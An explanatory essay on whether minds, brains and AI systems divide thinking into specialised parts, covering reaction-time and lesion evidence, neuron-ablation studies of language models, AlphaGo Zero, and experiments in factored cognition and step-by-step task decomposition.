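This is a good answer to how messages reach specialists, and it fits Dennett's requirement because checking a template can be very simple. But it works best when the form of a message shows which modules need it. "Hydrogen fuses in the Sun" doesn't look like a message about living things, so a module for living things will miss it if its template is narrow. With a template broad enough to accept anything that might matter, the module would have to examine nearly everything in the pool.

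The specialists could cooperate to make the connection. One might use the message about hydrogen to estimate the Sun's age, and another might turn that estimate into a limit on how long there has been life on Earth, which the module for living things would recognise. A distant fact can reach the right place this way, with each specialist making only a small, familiar step. But thousands of other chains would lead nowhere and still add their results to the pool, so something has to select which ones to continue. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggested that attention selects a little of the available information to share with all the specialists, while the rest stays local. This saves a lot of work if attention usually picks the right messages, but Fodor wanted an explanation of how anything could do that.

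Combining information from different subjects causes a similar problem. To think "the ball is to the left of the blue wall", a person has to put a position and a colour into one thought. Carruthers and others suggest that the language system does this, since a sentence can contain words for both. If so, a single system would connect many of the specialists, and a person who lost it should find such combinations difficult even if they could still judge positions and colours separately.

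*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) cites Fodor's view that the frame problem is a deep obstacle to general thinking, and puts the problem to language models as a written prompt. A good answer would be evidence that a model can pick out what matters in a situation described to it. It would be weaker evidence that the model can find a relevant fact the prompt doesn't hint at, and it wouldn't show whether the model contains anything like modules. One could test whether a model can find such facts by giving it a puzzle whose solution depends on a fact from an unrelated subject, after checking that it can state the fact when asked directly.

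Fodor was pessimistic about studying central systems. Scientists understand complicated things by isolating simple parts that behave much the same on their own as they do in place, and he thought belief formation had no such parts. If every process can draw on all the available information, there is also little reason for different kinds of thinking to occupy different places in the brain, so he thought there was "not much to be expected in the way of a neuropsychology of thought".

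## Do brains and trained neural networks separate into parts with different jobs?

Fodor doubted that thinking has separable parts, but he wrote before brain scanners were common and long before anyone could switch off selected parts of a program that reasons. Even with these tools, researchers rarely observe a part directly. They make a task harder or study a damaged system, and infer which parts would explain the effects.

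### Delays that add up

The psychologist Saul Sternberg found a way to look for separate steps in thinking using only people's reaction times. His additive-factor method, introduced in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), makes a task harder in two ways, first one at a time and then together. Suppose people have to name the colour of the ink in which they see a word. The experimenter can make the colour fainter, or can choose a word that names a different colour, such as "green" in red ink. These average times, in thousandths of a second, are invented:

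| | Matching word | Conflicting word, if the delays add | Conflicting word, if they interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colour | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Faint colour | 650 | 750 | 820 |

The faint colour alone adds 50 and the conflicting word alone adds 100. Suppose one stage identifies the colour, and a second stage finds and says its name once the first has finished. The total time is then the sum of the two stages. If faintness lengthens only the first stage and conflict only the second, the two together will add 150, as in the middle column. In the last column they add 220, so the faint colour adds 120 when the word conflicts, compared with 50 when it matches. This suggests that both changes affect the same stage.

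Stafford and Gurney ran an experiment of this kind, and the delays added. They argued that a single process affected by both changes could produce the same result. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that their simulation of such a process didn't produce it. In the simulation, the extra time for a conflicting word compared with a neutral one was 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 units at five strengths of colour. These times would be equal if the delays added.

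Sternberg accepts that additive delays are evidence for separate stages but not proof. Some models with processes that overlap in time also predict additive averages, though every such model he knew of contained distinct processes that could be changed separately. He also insists that a stage is a period of time, not a place. The same mechanism may work in two stages whose times add, as when a reader looks at a letter again after seeing the rest of the word.

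### Damage that spares something

Injuries can show more about how the brain is organized, but a single patient who has lost one ability and kept another is weak evidence that the two depend on separate parts. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a bad knee who can walk but not run. Both activities need the knee, but walking puts less strain on it.

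Psychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost the first ability and kept the second, and another patient has the reverse. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two people with reading problems. KT could read every regular word and every made-up word on the test, but only 47 per cent of words with irregular spellings. WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have one mechanism for applying spelling rules and another for recognising whole words.

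Another pair of patients differed in how well they could read abstract and concrete words. CAV could read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW could read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. If both kinds of word depended on a single supply of healthy tissue, the patient with more of it left would do at least as well on both. CAV did better on abstract words and PW on concrete ones, so a single supply can't explain the difference. The pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that the brain has one part for abstract words and another for concrete words.

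David Plaut showed in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) that this doesn't follow. He damaged a small neural network that had learned to map the letters of 40 words to their meanings, and those meanings to sounds. It represented each meaning as a pattern over 98 features. Some connections carried information from the letters towards the meaning. Others ran to and from a group of "clean-up" units, which adjusted an approximate meaning until it matched that of a word the network had learned.

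Concrete words had more features than abstract ones. If the letters of "dog" activate most of a dog's features but miss one, the others can help restore it. "Plea" has fewer features to help with this, so the network has to rely more on getting the meaning right from the letters. Removing connections from the letters therefore harmed abstract words most, and removing connections to the clean-up units harmed concrete words most. The network had the same double dissociation as the two patients, even though no part of it was dedicated to either kind of word.

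Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections contribute differently, so in a sense the network has parts with different jobs. But a psychologist who saw only the reading scores would have guessed the wrong jobs. A double dissociation is good evidence that two tasks depend on the system in different ways, but much weaker evidence that each task has its own separate part.

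Plaut also found that random damage to the same set of connections could sometimes produce either deficit. Malharin and colleagues looked for this in a simpler network, with 51 units for letters and 113 for features of meaning. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each to simulate a hundred patients, and removed 10 to 80 per cent of the connections at random. When they cut connections between letters and meanings, most of the patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Cutting connections among the meaning units produced only the concrete deficit.

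These networks are tiny, and a single unit in a small network can have so much influence that it behaves like a module. Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as they made their networks larger. Chance can also mislead researchers who study people. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that double dissociations in patients may just be the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose an injury harms two abilities equally on average, but the difference between a patient's two scores varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 patients, about 23 will be at least 20 points worse on the first ability and another 23 at least 20 points worse on the second. Anyone who publishes only the most striking case from each end will have a double dissociation, so evidence from whole groups of patients is safer.

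### Language and hard problems

The separation between language and reasoning has better support than most. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings from neuroscience. A network of areas, on the left side of the brain in most people, handles words and grammar. Damage to it can cause severe problems with language while leaving formal reasoning intact. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three people with such damage who could no longer use word order to tell who did what to whom in a sentence, but could still subtract, where the order of the numbers also matters.

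Arithmetic, logic and reading computer code rely instead on the multiple demand network, a set of areas mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes. John Duncan, who ran the goal-neglect experiments, gave it this name because it becomes active during many kinds of difficult task. Han and colleagues also list a network for reasoning about other people's minds and another for predicting how physical objects will behave.

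In a 2018 paper, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues compared the language and multiple demand networks in 80 people with brain injuries. The more damage a person had in the multiple demand network, the worse they did on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material. Damage to the language network didn't predict performance on these tests, but did predict difficulty producing words quickly. This is a double dissociation across a whole group, so it doesn't depend on a few extreme cases.

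The multiple demand network is a distinct part of the brain, in that it has its own location and can be damaged separately, but it isn't specialised for any one subject. Removing it would impair algebra, planning and puzzle-solving alike, much as Kovacs and Conway's theory of executive processes would predict. Fodor was therefore too pessimistic about finding anything in the brain that corresponds to general thinking. He could still reply that knowing where general thinking happens doesn't explain how a person picks out the one relevant fact from everything they know.

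The network may also have divisions, since both divisions that Hampshire and colleagues reported were in areas of this kind. Other researchers think it's a mistake to look for general intelligence in any one set of areas. Julien Dubois and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 884 young adults at rest for an hour each and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. From these measurements they could predict about 20 per cent of the variation in general intelligence. No single region or network was necessary for the prediction, because the relevant information was spread redundantly across the brain. Aron Barbey has similarly proposed that general intelligence comes from how the whole brain is connected and how flexibly it can change between patterns of activity.

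These findings are compatible with Woolgar's because the scans predicted differences between healthy people, while the injuries showed what a person can't do without. One brain may perform better than another with the same parts because its parts are better connected, and losing a part would still remove the abilities that depend on it. But if Barbey is right, a complete list of the brain's parts would leave out much of what makes one person more intelligent than another.

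### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Anyone with a copy of a language model can switch off a few thousand chosen "neurons" and see what happens, which nobody can do in a healthy person's brain. A model's neurons are units that each hold a number, called an activation, while the model processes text. Han and colleagues used this method to study whether language models divide up thinking as the brain does.

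They gave 46 tasks to six models released in 2024 and early 2025, the largest about five times the size of the smallest. Eight tasks tested language, twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested reasoning about physical objects, and nine tested reasoning about people. Every problem came in two versions, with a small difference that changed the answer. For example, changing "the key" to "the keys" changes the correct verb from "is" to "are". In one task about people, Ali has just won a competition in one version and lost it in the other, and the model has to say how he feels.

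For each neuron, the researchers calculated

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. If a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that responds to the plural but has no effect on the verb scores zero. The researchers then took the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task and compared the lists.

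The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both their lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. When a computer sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps, the groups closely matched the four domains. Arithmetic and code, for instance, shared more neurons with each other than either did with physical reasoning.

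Overlap alone doesn't show that the neurons affect the model's answers, so the researchers also interfered with them. They took the top neurons for one task and gave the model a problem from another task. While the model worked on the original version of the problem, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones the neurons would have had on an alternative version. This gave the model misleading information through a small number of neurons and left the rest alone. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 when they came from different domains.

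| Domain of the disabled neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has so many tasks that it supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Some of these tasks are also very similar, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two written as words. If each domain counts equally, the difference is still large, with an average fall of about 19 points within a domain and 2.4 outside it.

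In one demonstration, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they disabled its language neurons, it made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they disabled its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew the wrong conclusions.

The result for social reasoning is weaker. The social neurons affected other social tasks more than tasks in other domains, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074). The effects of social neurons and other neurons on social tasks didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.146). Social tasks also shared the fewest neurons with one another, at 8.6 per cent. One possible reason is that social tasks don't form a single domain. Working out what someone believes, recognising who is whose boss, and judging whether an action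 is moral, for example, may need different abilities.

Han and colleagues also ran the tasks on the smallest version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model hundreds of times smaller than the others. It got both versions of a problem right 77 per cent of the time on language tasks, but at most 9 per cent of the time on any kind of reasoning. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and GPT-2 did worse because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. GPT-2's neurons separated language from everything else but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

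The GPT-2 result counts against the idea that the separation comes only from the vocabulary of the tasks, since GPT-2 also represents the meanings of words about people and objects. Comparing the wording of the tasks also reproduced the four domains much less well than comparing neurons did. But the GPT-2 result is weaker evidence that the separation comes from being able to reason. The method looks for neurons that respond to the difference between two versions of a problem, so it can hardly find them in a model that doesn't distinguish the two versions. A better comparison would follow one model through training and check whether its neurons separate as it learns to solve the problems.

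### Beyond the top 0.1 per cent

The separation is clearest among the most important neurons, and it fades as the lists get longer:

| Share of neurons included | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Longer lists overlap more by chance, but two random lists that each contain 5 per cent of the neurons would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent. In the one model where the researchers varied the number of disabled neurons, disabling the top 5 per cent for a domain reduced accuracy by 43.0 points in that domain and by 16.6 in others. Disabling the top 0.1 per cent reduced it by 18.3 and 2.0 points. The models seem to have small groups of specialised neurons as well as many neurons that are shared across domains.

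For lists of the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, an overlap of 3 per cent is far more than chance would produce. In the smallest of the six models, each list has 1,311 of about 1.3 million neurons, so two random lists would share only one or two. Lists for tasks in different domains shared about 80, and lists for tasks in the same domain shared about 260. Some of the overlap between domains may be coincidence, which is more likely because the important neurons are mostly in the same layers.

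The method could also miss a general process. Suppose that some neurons keep track of the instructions, and that the model needs these neurons for every task. The instructions are usually the same in both versions of a problem, so these neurons would have the same activations in both and score zero. The researchers would therefore never list them or disable them. For the same reason, factor analysis misses abilities that don't vary.

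Han and colleagues use formal reasoning in the models as the counterpart of the multiple demand network, which helps people with many kinds of hard problem. But disabling the neurons for formal reasoning barely affected the other domains, so those neurons seem more specialized for arithmetic, logic and code. If the models have anything like the multiple demand network, it may be among the neurons that this method can't find.

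Han and colleagues suggest that separation may be a general principle of intelligent systems, because brains and language models developed it under different pressures. A brain saves energy by using few neurons at a time, but a model's training doesn't reward this. They think separation instead keeps different kinds of processing from interfering with one another, and keeps learning in one domain from overwriting what was learned in another. This is plausible, but brains and language models are not fully independent examples, because the models learned from text written by people, who may have passed on some of their own divisions between subjects. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so the match with brain networks is partly an assumption.

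Simon's idea of near-decomposability requires parts to interact weakly as well as do different jobs. Han and colleagues examined the neurons within each layer but not the attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Most of their tasks also test one domain at a time. They point out that a reader following a detective story has to combine the suspects' motives with the path of a bullet. Disabling neurons while a model works on problems like that would show much more about how far the parts depend on one another.

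### A workspace that many processes share

In Baars's global workspace theory, the brain's specialised processes share a few selected results through a common workspace. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, started from this theory and looked for a similar workspace in language models (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

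At each word, a language model has a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers wanted to know which words a given state of this list makes the model ready to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list at layer ℓ and word t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same word or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t affects h_final,t′. The researchers averaged it over positions in a thousand texts so that it would reflect the model's general readiness to output a word, not its use of the word in one text. Multiplying the current list by J_ℓ and converting the result into words ranks the words by how ready the model is to output them. The researchers call the states that combine a small number of these words the "J-space".

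When Claude was asked to count to five while introspecting, the ranking included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the question nor the answer. In another example, from Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. One representation therefore serves several operations, as the contents of a workspace should under the theory.

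The researchers also suppressed the J-space. The model could still write fluently, understand its input and recall simple facts, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. In its summary, Anthropic goes further than the paper's introduction and states that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This is a single dissociation, so complex reasoning might have failed first because any damage affects it more. Han and colleagues found roughly the opposite pattern when they disabled language neurons, which harmed grammar but left reasoning largely intact. But they used different models and a different method, so the two results don't yet make a proper double dissociation.

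The model differs from the brain in important ways. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors competing to get into the workspace, and information passes through the model's layers in one direction, without the loops that the brain theory relies on. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to single words or pieces of words. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several exchanges with the Anthropic team, whose report was still changing partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny was useful, but it isn't a replication by another laboratory.

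The two sets of findings fit together well, since a model could have specialised neurons for arithmetic and for people's feelings and pass some of their results through a common workspace. Researchers could test this by suppressing the J-space in Han's models and repeating the 46 tasks, along with new ones that combine two domains. If the workspace connects the specialised neurons, performance should drop most on the combined tasks. The workspace would then be a fairly narrow interface between them, since it holds only a small part of what the model represents. But the specialised neurons might also exchange information outside the J-space, and nobody has measured how much.

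### A Go program with two parts

When engineers build a system from parts, they can measure what each part contributes. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program combined a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network proposed promising moves and estimated the chance of winning. The search tried sequences of those moves, used the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and chose the move that came out best.

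The complete program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use to compare their strength. When the network played its top-ranked move without any search, its rating was 3,055. On this scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a gap of 2,130 points means odds of 10^(2,130/400), or about 210,000 to 1, in favor of the complete program. Nobody played enough games to check these odds, but the search clearly made the program much stronger.

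The network was still a strong player by itself. Its rating of 3,055 was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and that version used search. Unlike the delays in Sternberg's method, the contributions of the network and the search don't add, so we can't divide the full program's rating of 5,185 into 3,055 points from the network and 2,130 from the search. Without the network, the search would have nothing to indicate which moves to try or how good the resulting positions were, and the program would lose far more than 3,055/5,185 of its ability to win games.

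The network's own strength also came partly from the search. During training, the search usually found better moves than the network had suggested, and the network learned to suggest those moves. Switching off the search in the finished program doesn't undo what the network learned from it. Similarly, a person who loses an ability as an adult may still benefit from what the rest of their mind learned through it.

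DeepMind's engineers also tried joining two parts of AlphaGo. Earlier versions had one network to suggest moves and another to estimate the chance of winning. When the engineers replaced these with a single network, it was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at judging positions, and the program gained about 600 Elo points. They attributed the gain partly to more efficient computing, but mainly to both jobs using the same representation of the board. The program was therefore stronger with its two kinds of judgement combined, even though separating search from judgement worked very well in Go.

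## Can people or programs who each see only a small piece solve a hard problem together?

AlphaGo Zero's network and search procedure both worked from the whole board, but de Prony's adders each had only one sheet of numbers and didn't need to know what it was for. Dividing up thinking would be far more useful if people or programs with that little information could also solve problems that have no ready-made procedure. Researchers have run several experiments to test whether they can.

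### A tree of assistants

The non-profit research group Ought studied this as factored cognition. *Factored Cognition* describes the approach as breaking reasoning down into "many small and mostly independent tasks". In its introductory thought experiment, you have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. You can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that you get their answers immediately. Each copy can then hand out tasks to 100 copies of its own, and so on. If everyone uses the full fifteen minutes, one level of copies provides about 25 hours of work, two levels provide about 2,500 hours, and three levels provide about 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work.

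The tree comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, whose idealised version has unlimited depth. He wanted to train programs to answer questions too hard for any one person. People would do the small steps, a program would learn to imitate them, and copies of the program would then replace the assistants.

Suppose a town council wants to know whether it would be cheaper over the next thirty years to repair its iron bridge or replace it. The woman at the top of the tree can't survey a bridge in fifteen minutes, so she asks one assistant what a repair would cost and how long it would last, and another assistant the same about a new bridge. The first assistant is also short of time, so he asks one person how much of the iron has rusted, another what new iron costs, and a third how quickly traffic wears it out. Each of these three can find the answer in a document, and the one who looks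 up the price of iron is never told that the council is choosing between a repair and a new bridge. The assistant combines their answers and reports that a repair would cost £2 million and last ten years. The other assistant reports that a new bridge would cost £5 million and last sixty. Three repairs would cost £6 million over the thirty years, so the woman recommends a new bridge.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

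Ought (2020) tried a very shallow tree with people. A staff member read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The staff member then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using several smaller claims supported by short quotations from the review. Someone else who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

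The judges never saw the review. Some saw one of the smaller claims with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely that claim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and the smaller ones, and estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the smaller ones were true. Each step had at least four judges, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. For comparison, other judges saw the main claim alone or with a few quotations.

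| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the main claim | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The main claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results. In the bottom row, the best rule was in effect to reject a step if even one judge rated it below 23 per cent. Two other rules Ought tried gave 59 and 55 per cent, where random guessing would give about 50. The results also don't show that splitting the argument into steps worked any better than giving people the quotations and the main claim together.

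Part of the problem is that an argument fails if any one of its steps fails. The longer arguments had about four steps on average. If judges pass a sound step 85 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a sound four-step argument passes with probability 0.85⁴, or 52 per cent, so nearly half of the true claims would fail.

Ought examined nine false claims that passed under a looser rule, and in eight of them the judges hadn't noticed that essential evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims supporting it established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The person writing the rebuttal could only quote the review, so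 they couldn't point out that evidence was missing.

Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would have realised they were immature adults (one had finished college), but the clues were scattered and a rebuttal could hold only 200 characters of text. True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may spend a paragraph describing scenes that together make a film sound excellent without writing a sentence of praise that anyone could quote.

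How strongly a quotation supports a claim therefore depends on the rest of the review, much as Fodor thought the support for a belief depends on everything else a person believes. Ought expects larger trees to handle this better because they would leave room to discuss such nuances, but it hasn't shown that they do. Its staff had also picked claims that suited small trees, so the results might have been worse with claims chosen by someone else.

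### Passing a puzzle down the line

Ought also tried what it called relay programming. People took turns working on a programming puzzle for a few minutes each and left notes in a shared document for the next person. A participant later told John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, that it had gone badly. Players used up their turns reading the notes and repeating one another's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

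This is one participant's account, reported second-hand, but it fits a prediction another researcher wrote down before anyone played. He thought that explaining everything would slow people down at least fifty-fold on a hard puzzle. If one person could solve it in five hours, the relay would need at least 250 hours, or 1,500 turns of ten minutes. On an easier puzzle, he thought the fifth player or so might work out the answer and ignore the first four. The group would then have given several people in turn a chance to solve the whole puzzle, rather than dividing the thinking among them.

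### Who finds the pieces?

Wentworth wasn't surprised by the relay either, because he thinks people are bad at dividing up mental work and that anyone who has had an office job has seen it. One of his examples is a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract together. The owner knows what she wants but not what the law allows, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a much better contract. Businesses have had centuries to find a good way to divide this job, and would have profited from finding one.

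He offered this as a deliberately one-sided argument from experience, and others with different experience disagreed. Companies do things that no individual could, partly by dividing the work among their employees. This can be worthwhile even if coordinating takes some effort. But employees at most of those companies can talk to each other for years, while a member of Christiano's tree has fifteen minutes.

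A related objection is that choosing the right subproblems may be most of the work of solving a problem. The woman with the bridge knew at once which two questions to ask, but a mathematician looking for a proof often discovers what to ask only after answering several questions that lead nowhere. Asking an assistant "What should I ask?" doesn't help much, because anyone who could answer that would have nearly solved the problem.

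One critic of factored cognition put this into a simple model. People who understand a problem better ask better questions about it, so suppose each answer increases a person's understanding by 10 per cent. Ten answers multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and a hundred answers by nearly 14,000. Someone with fifteen minutes can get through only a few rounds of asking and learning, however good the answers are. A person who thinks alone for decades can get through millions, and would end up far ahead even if each round helped a thousandth as much. Nobody has measured the percentage, and no real person's understanding grows like this indefinitely. Still, the model shows how a tree could work more hours than a lone thinker and understand less.

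Language models can split a problem into pieces themselves when the division is easy. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, had a model split problems into smaller ones, solve those, and merge the results. In one example, it had to replace the words Lucy, Abdou and Olivier with their lengths plus one, reverse the list, and give the first two items. One branch counted the letters (4, 5 and 7) and added one to each. Another used that result and reversed it to get 8, 6, 5. The model then answered 8 and 6. When working on a subproblem, the model was not shown the larger problems it came from, so each subproblem's description had to contain everything needed to solve it.

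On short lists this worked no better than reasoning through the problem in one go, because splitting and merging gave the model more chances to make mistakes. On longer lists it did better for a similar amount of computing. When the task was to replace words with their lengths and reverse the order, the advantage appeared between five and seven words. When the task was to join up letters taken from each word, it appeared between ten and twenty words or between twenty and fifty, depending on the examples the model had seen and the method it was compared with. This is good evidence that splitting can be worthwhile, but only for problems in which almost any division would do, such as taking the second letter of each of ninety words, where the list can be cut anywhere.

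### The fact that nobody asked for

Another critic objects that in ordinary thinking, anything a person knows can come to mind at any moment and interrupt. He compares the mind to a meeting where one colleague says nothing for an hour, then speaks up when somebody proposes an idea he tried last week without success. In factored cognition, that colleague would have given his report and left before anyone proposed the idea.

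The bridge shows how this could go wrong. The person who checked the rust may have read in the same survey that the county will soon ban lorries from the bridge, but he reports only the rust because that is all he was asked about. Without lorries, a repair would last thirty years instead of ten, and repairing the bridge would cost £2 million, compared with £5 million for replacing it. Everyone in the tree has answered their own question correctly, but the final recommendation is still to replace the bridge, which would cost £3 million more than repairing it.

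The assistants could add to their answers anything else that seemed important. In a tree with two full levels, that could give the woman 10,000 extra remarks to read in fifteen minutes. Her immediate assistants could select the best ones, but they would need to know what she was trying to decide. Telling everyone that defeats some of the tree's purpose, though giving each assistant the council's question in one sentence would take very little time and would probably have saved the bridge. A fuller version of Christiano's tree also lets people return to an assistant they have already consulted, or refer someone else to that assistant. This would help if the woman suspected that the man who checked the rust knew something about lorries.

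### Trees too big to test

Supporters of factored cognition think Ought's experiments are weak evidence against Christiano's tree. The tree's members are all copies of one another, so they have no rivalries, and they could work out a good system for cooperating once and then all use it, whereas a company has to teach its system to every new employee.

The tree could also be far bigger than any company. If every member had two assistants and the tree had 100 levels, it would contain about 10³⁰ members. Unlike an ordinary team, they could try huge numbers of ways to divide a problem and keep whichever worked best. Nobody could hire that many people, but Christiano's method tries to imitate such a tree in stages. A program first learns to do by itself what a person can do with two assistants. Copies of that program then serve as the assistants in the next round, so each round adds a level. If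 the programs learned perfectly, 99 rounds would be enough to imitate all 100 levels. An experiment in which a few people pass notes for ten minutes each can't show that this method would fail.

A trial with a few people can't show whether a much larger group would succeed. The argument from size also depends on somebody being able to recognise the right answer. Simon's burglar could open the faulty safe because each dial clicked at the correct setting. A tree that looks for a mathematical proof has a similar check, since a computer can verify every line of a formal proof. The woman with the bridge would have a thousand conflicting recommendations and no such way to tell which was right. Wentworth expects large trees to make this worse. If people at each level pass on the answers that convince them, the answers that reach the top will be very convincing but may be false, even if everybody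 is honest.

### A million moves without a mistake

Much of this disagreement disappears if somebody has already divided the problem into pieces. The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, each smaller than the one below it. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so twenty disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole solution could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

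*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a small, cheap model to solve the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a wrong move. Each call gave the model a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned one move and the new position. The next call started from that output, without the earlier history.

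A model that gets 99 per cent of the moves right has practically no chance of getting a million right in a row. The researchers therefore asked for each move repeatedly until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, k.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, and that all the wrong votes are for the same wrong move. If the right move wins after w wrong votes, it has received w + k votes itself. Any particular sequence of votes like this has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swap the right and wrong votes, and the sequence becomes one in which the wrong move wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Every sequence has exactly one mirror image, so the right move is also (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win overall. One of them has to win eventually, which gives

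P(the right move wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For the whole puzzle, this has to happen 1,048,575 times. If p is 0.99 and mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that the wrong move wins a vote | Chance of solving the whole puzzle | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 0.34 | 3.06 |
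| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 | 4.08 |

If a model makes one mistake in a hundred moves, raising the required lead from three to four takes a third more work but makes success almost certain instead of unlikely. Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three because their model usually made about one mistake in a thousand moves. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the puzzle.

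Voting works this well only because the steps are so small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, and each move were 99 per cent reliable, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct. The researchers would have had to pay for tens of thousands of answers, on average, to get two correct ones.

The method also needs the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If the model gives the right move 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong move 60 per cent of the time, waiting until one move leads by four votes lowers the chance of choosing the right one from 40 to 16 per cent. Mistakes that the calls share also cause trouble, and one move in the real run took eighteen rounds of voting.

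The researchers also assumed that the task had already been divided. They gave the model the strategy because they wanted to measure how well it could carry out a plan, not whether it could think of one. A short conventional program solves the same puzzle. The result still shows that a task with a million steps, each dependent on the one before, can be divided safely. It doesn't address Wentworth's complaint, which was about finding the steps. And since every call used an entire language model to move one disk, the experiment divided the task but not the mechanism that performed it, as de Prony did with his adders.

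### A program translated in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes a much messier job, translating the software Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, and mistakes in handling memory kept making it crash. Rust detects many such mistakes before a program runs. Sumner thought a small team would need a year to translate Bun by hand. In May 2026 he did it in eleven days, using about fifty automated workflows in which as many as 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked in parallel.

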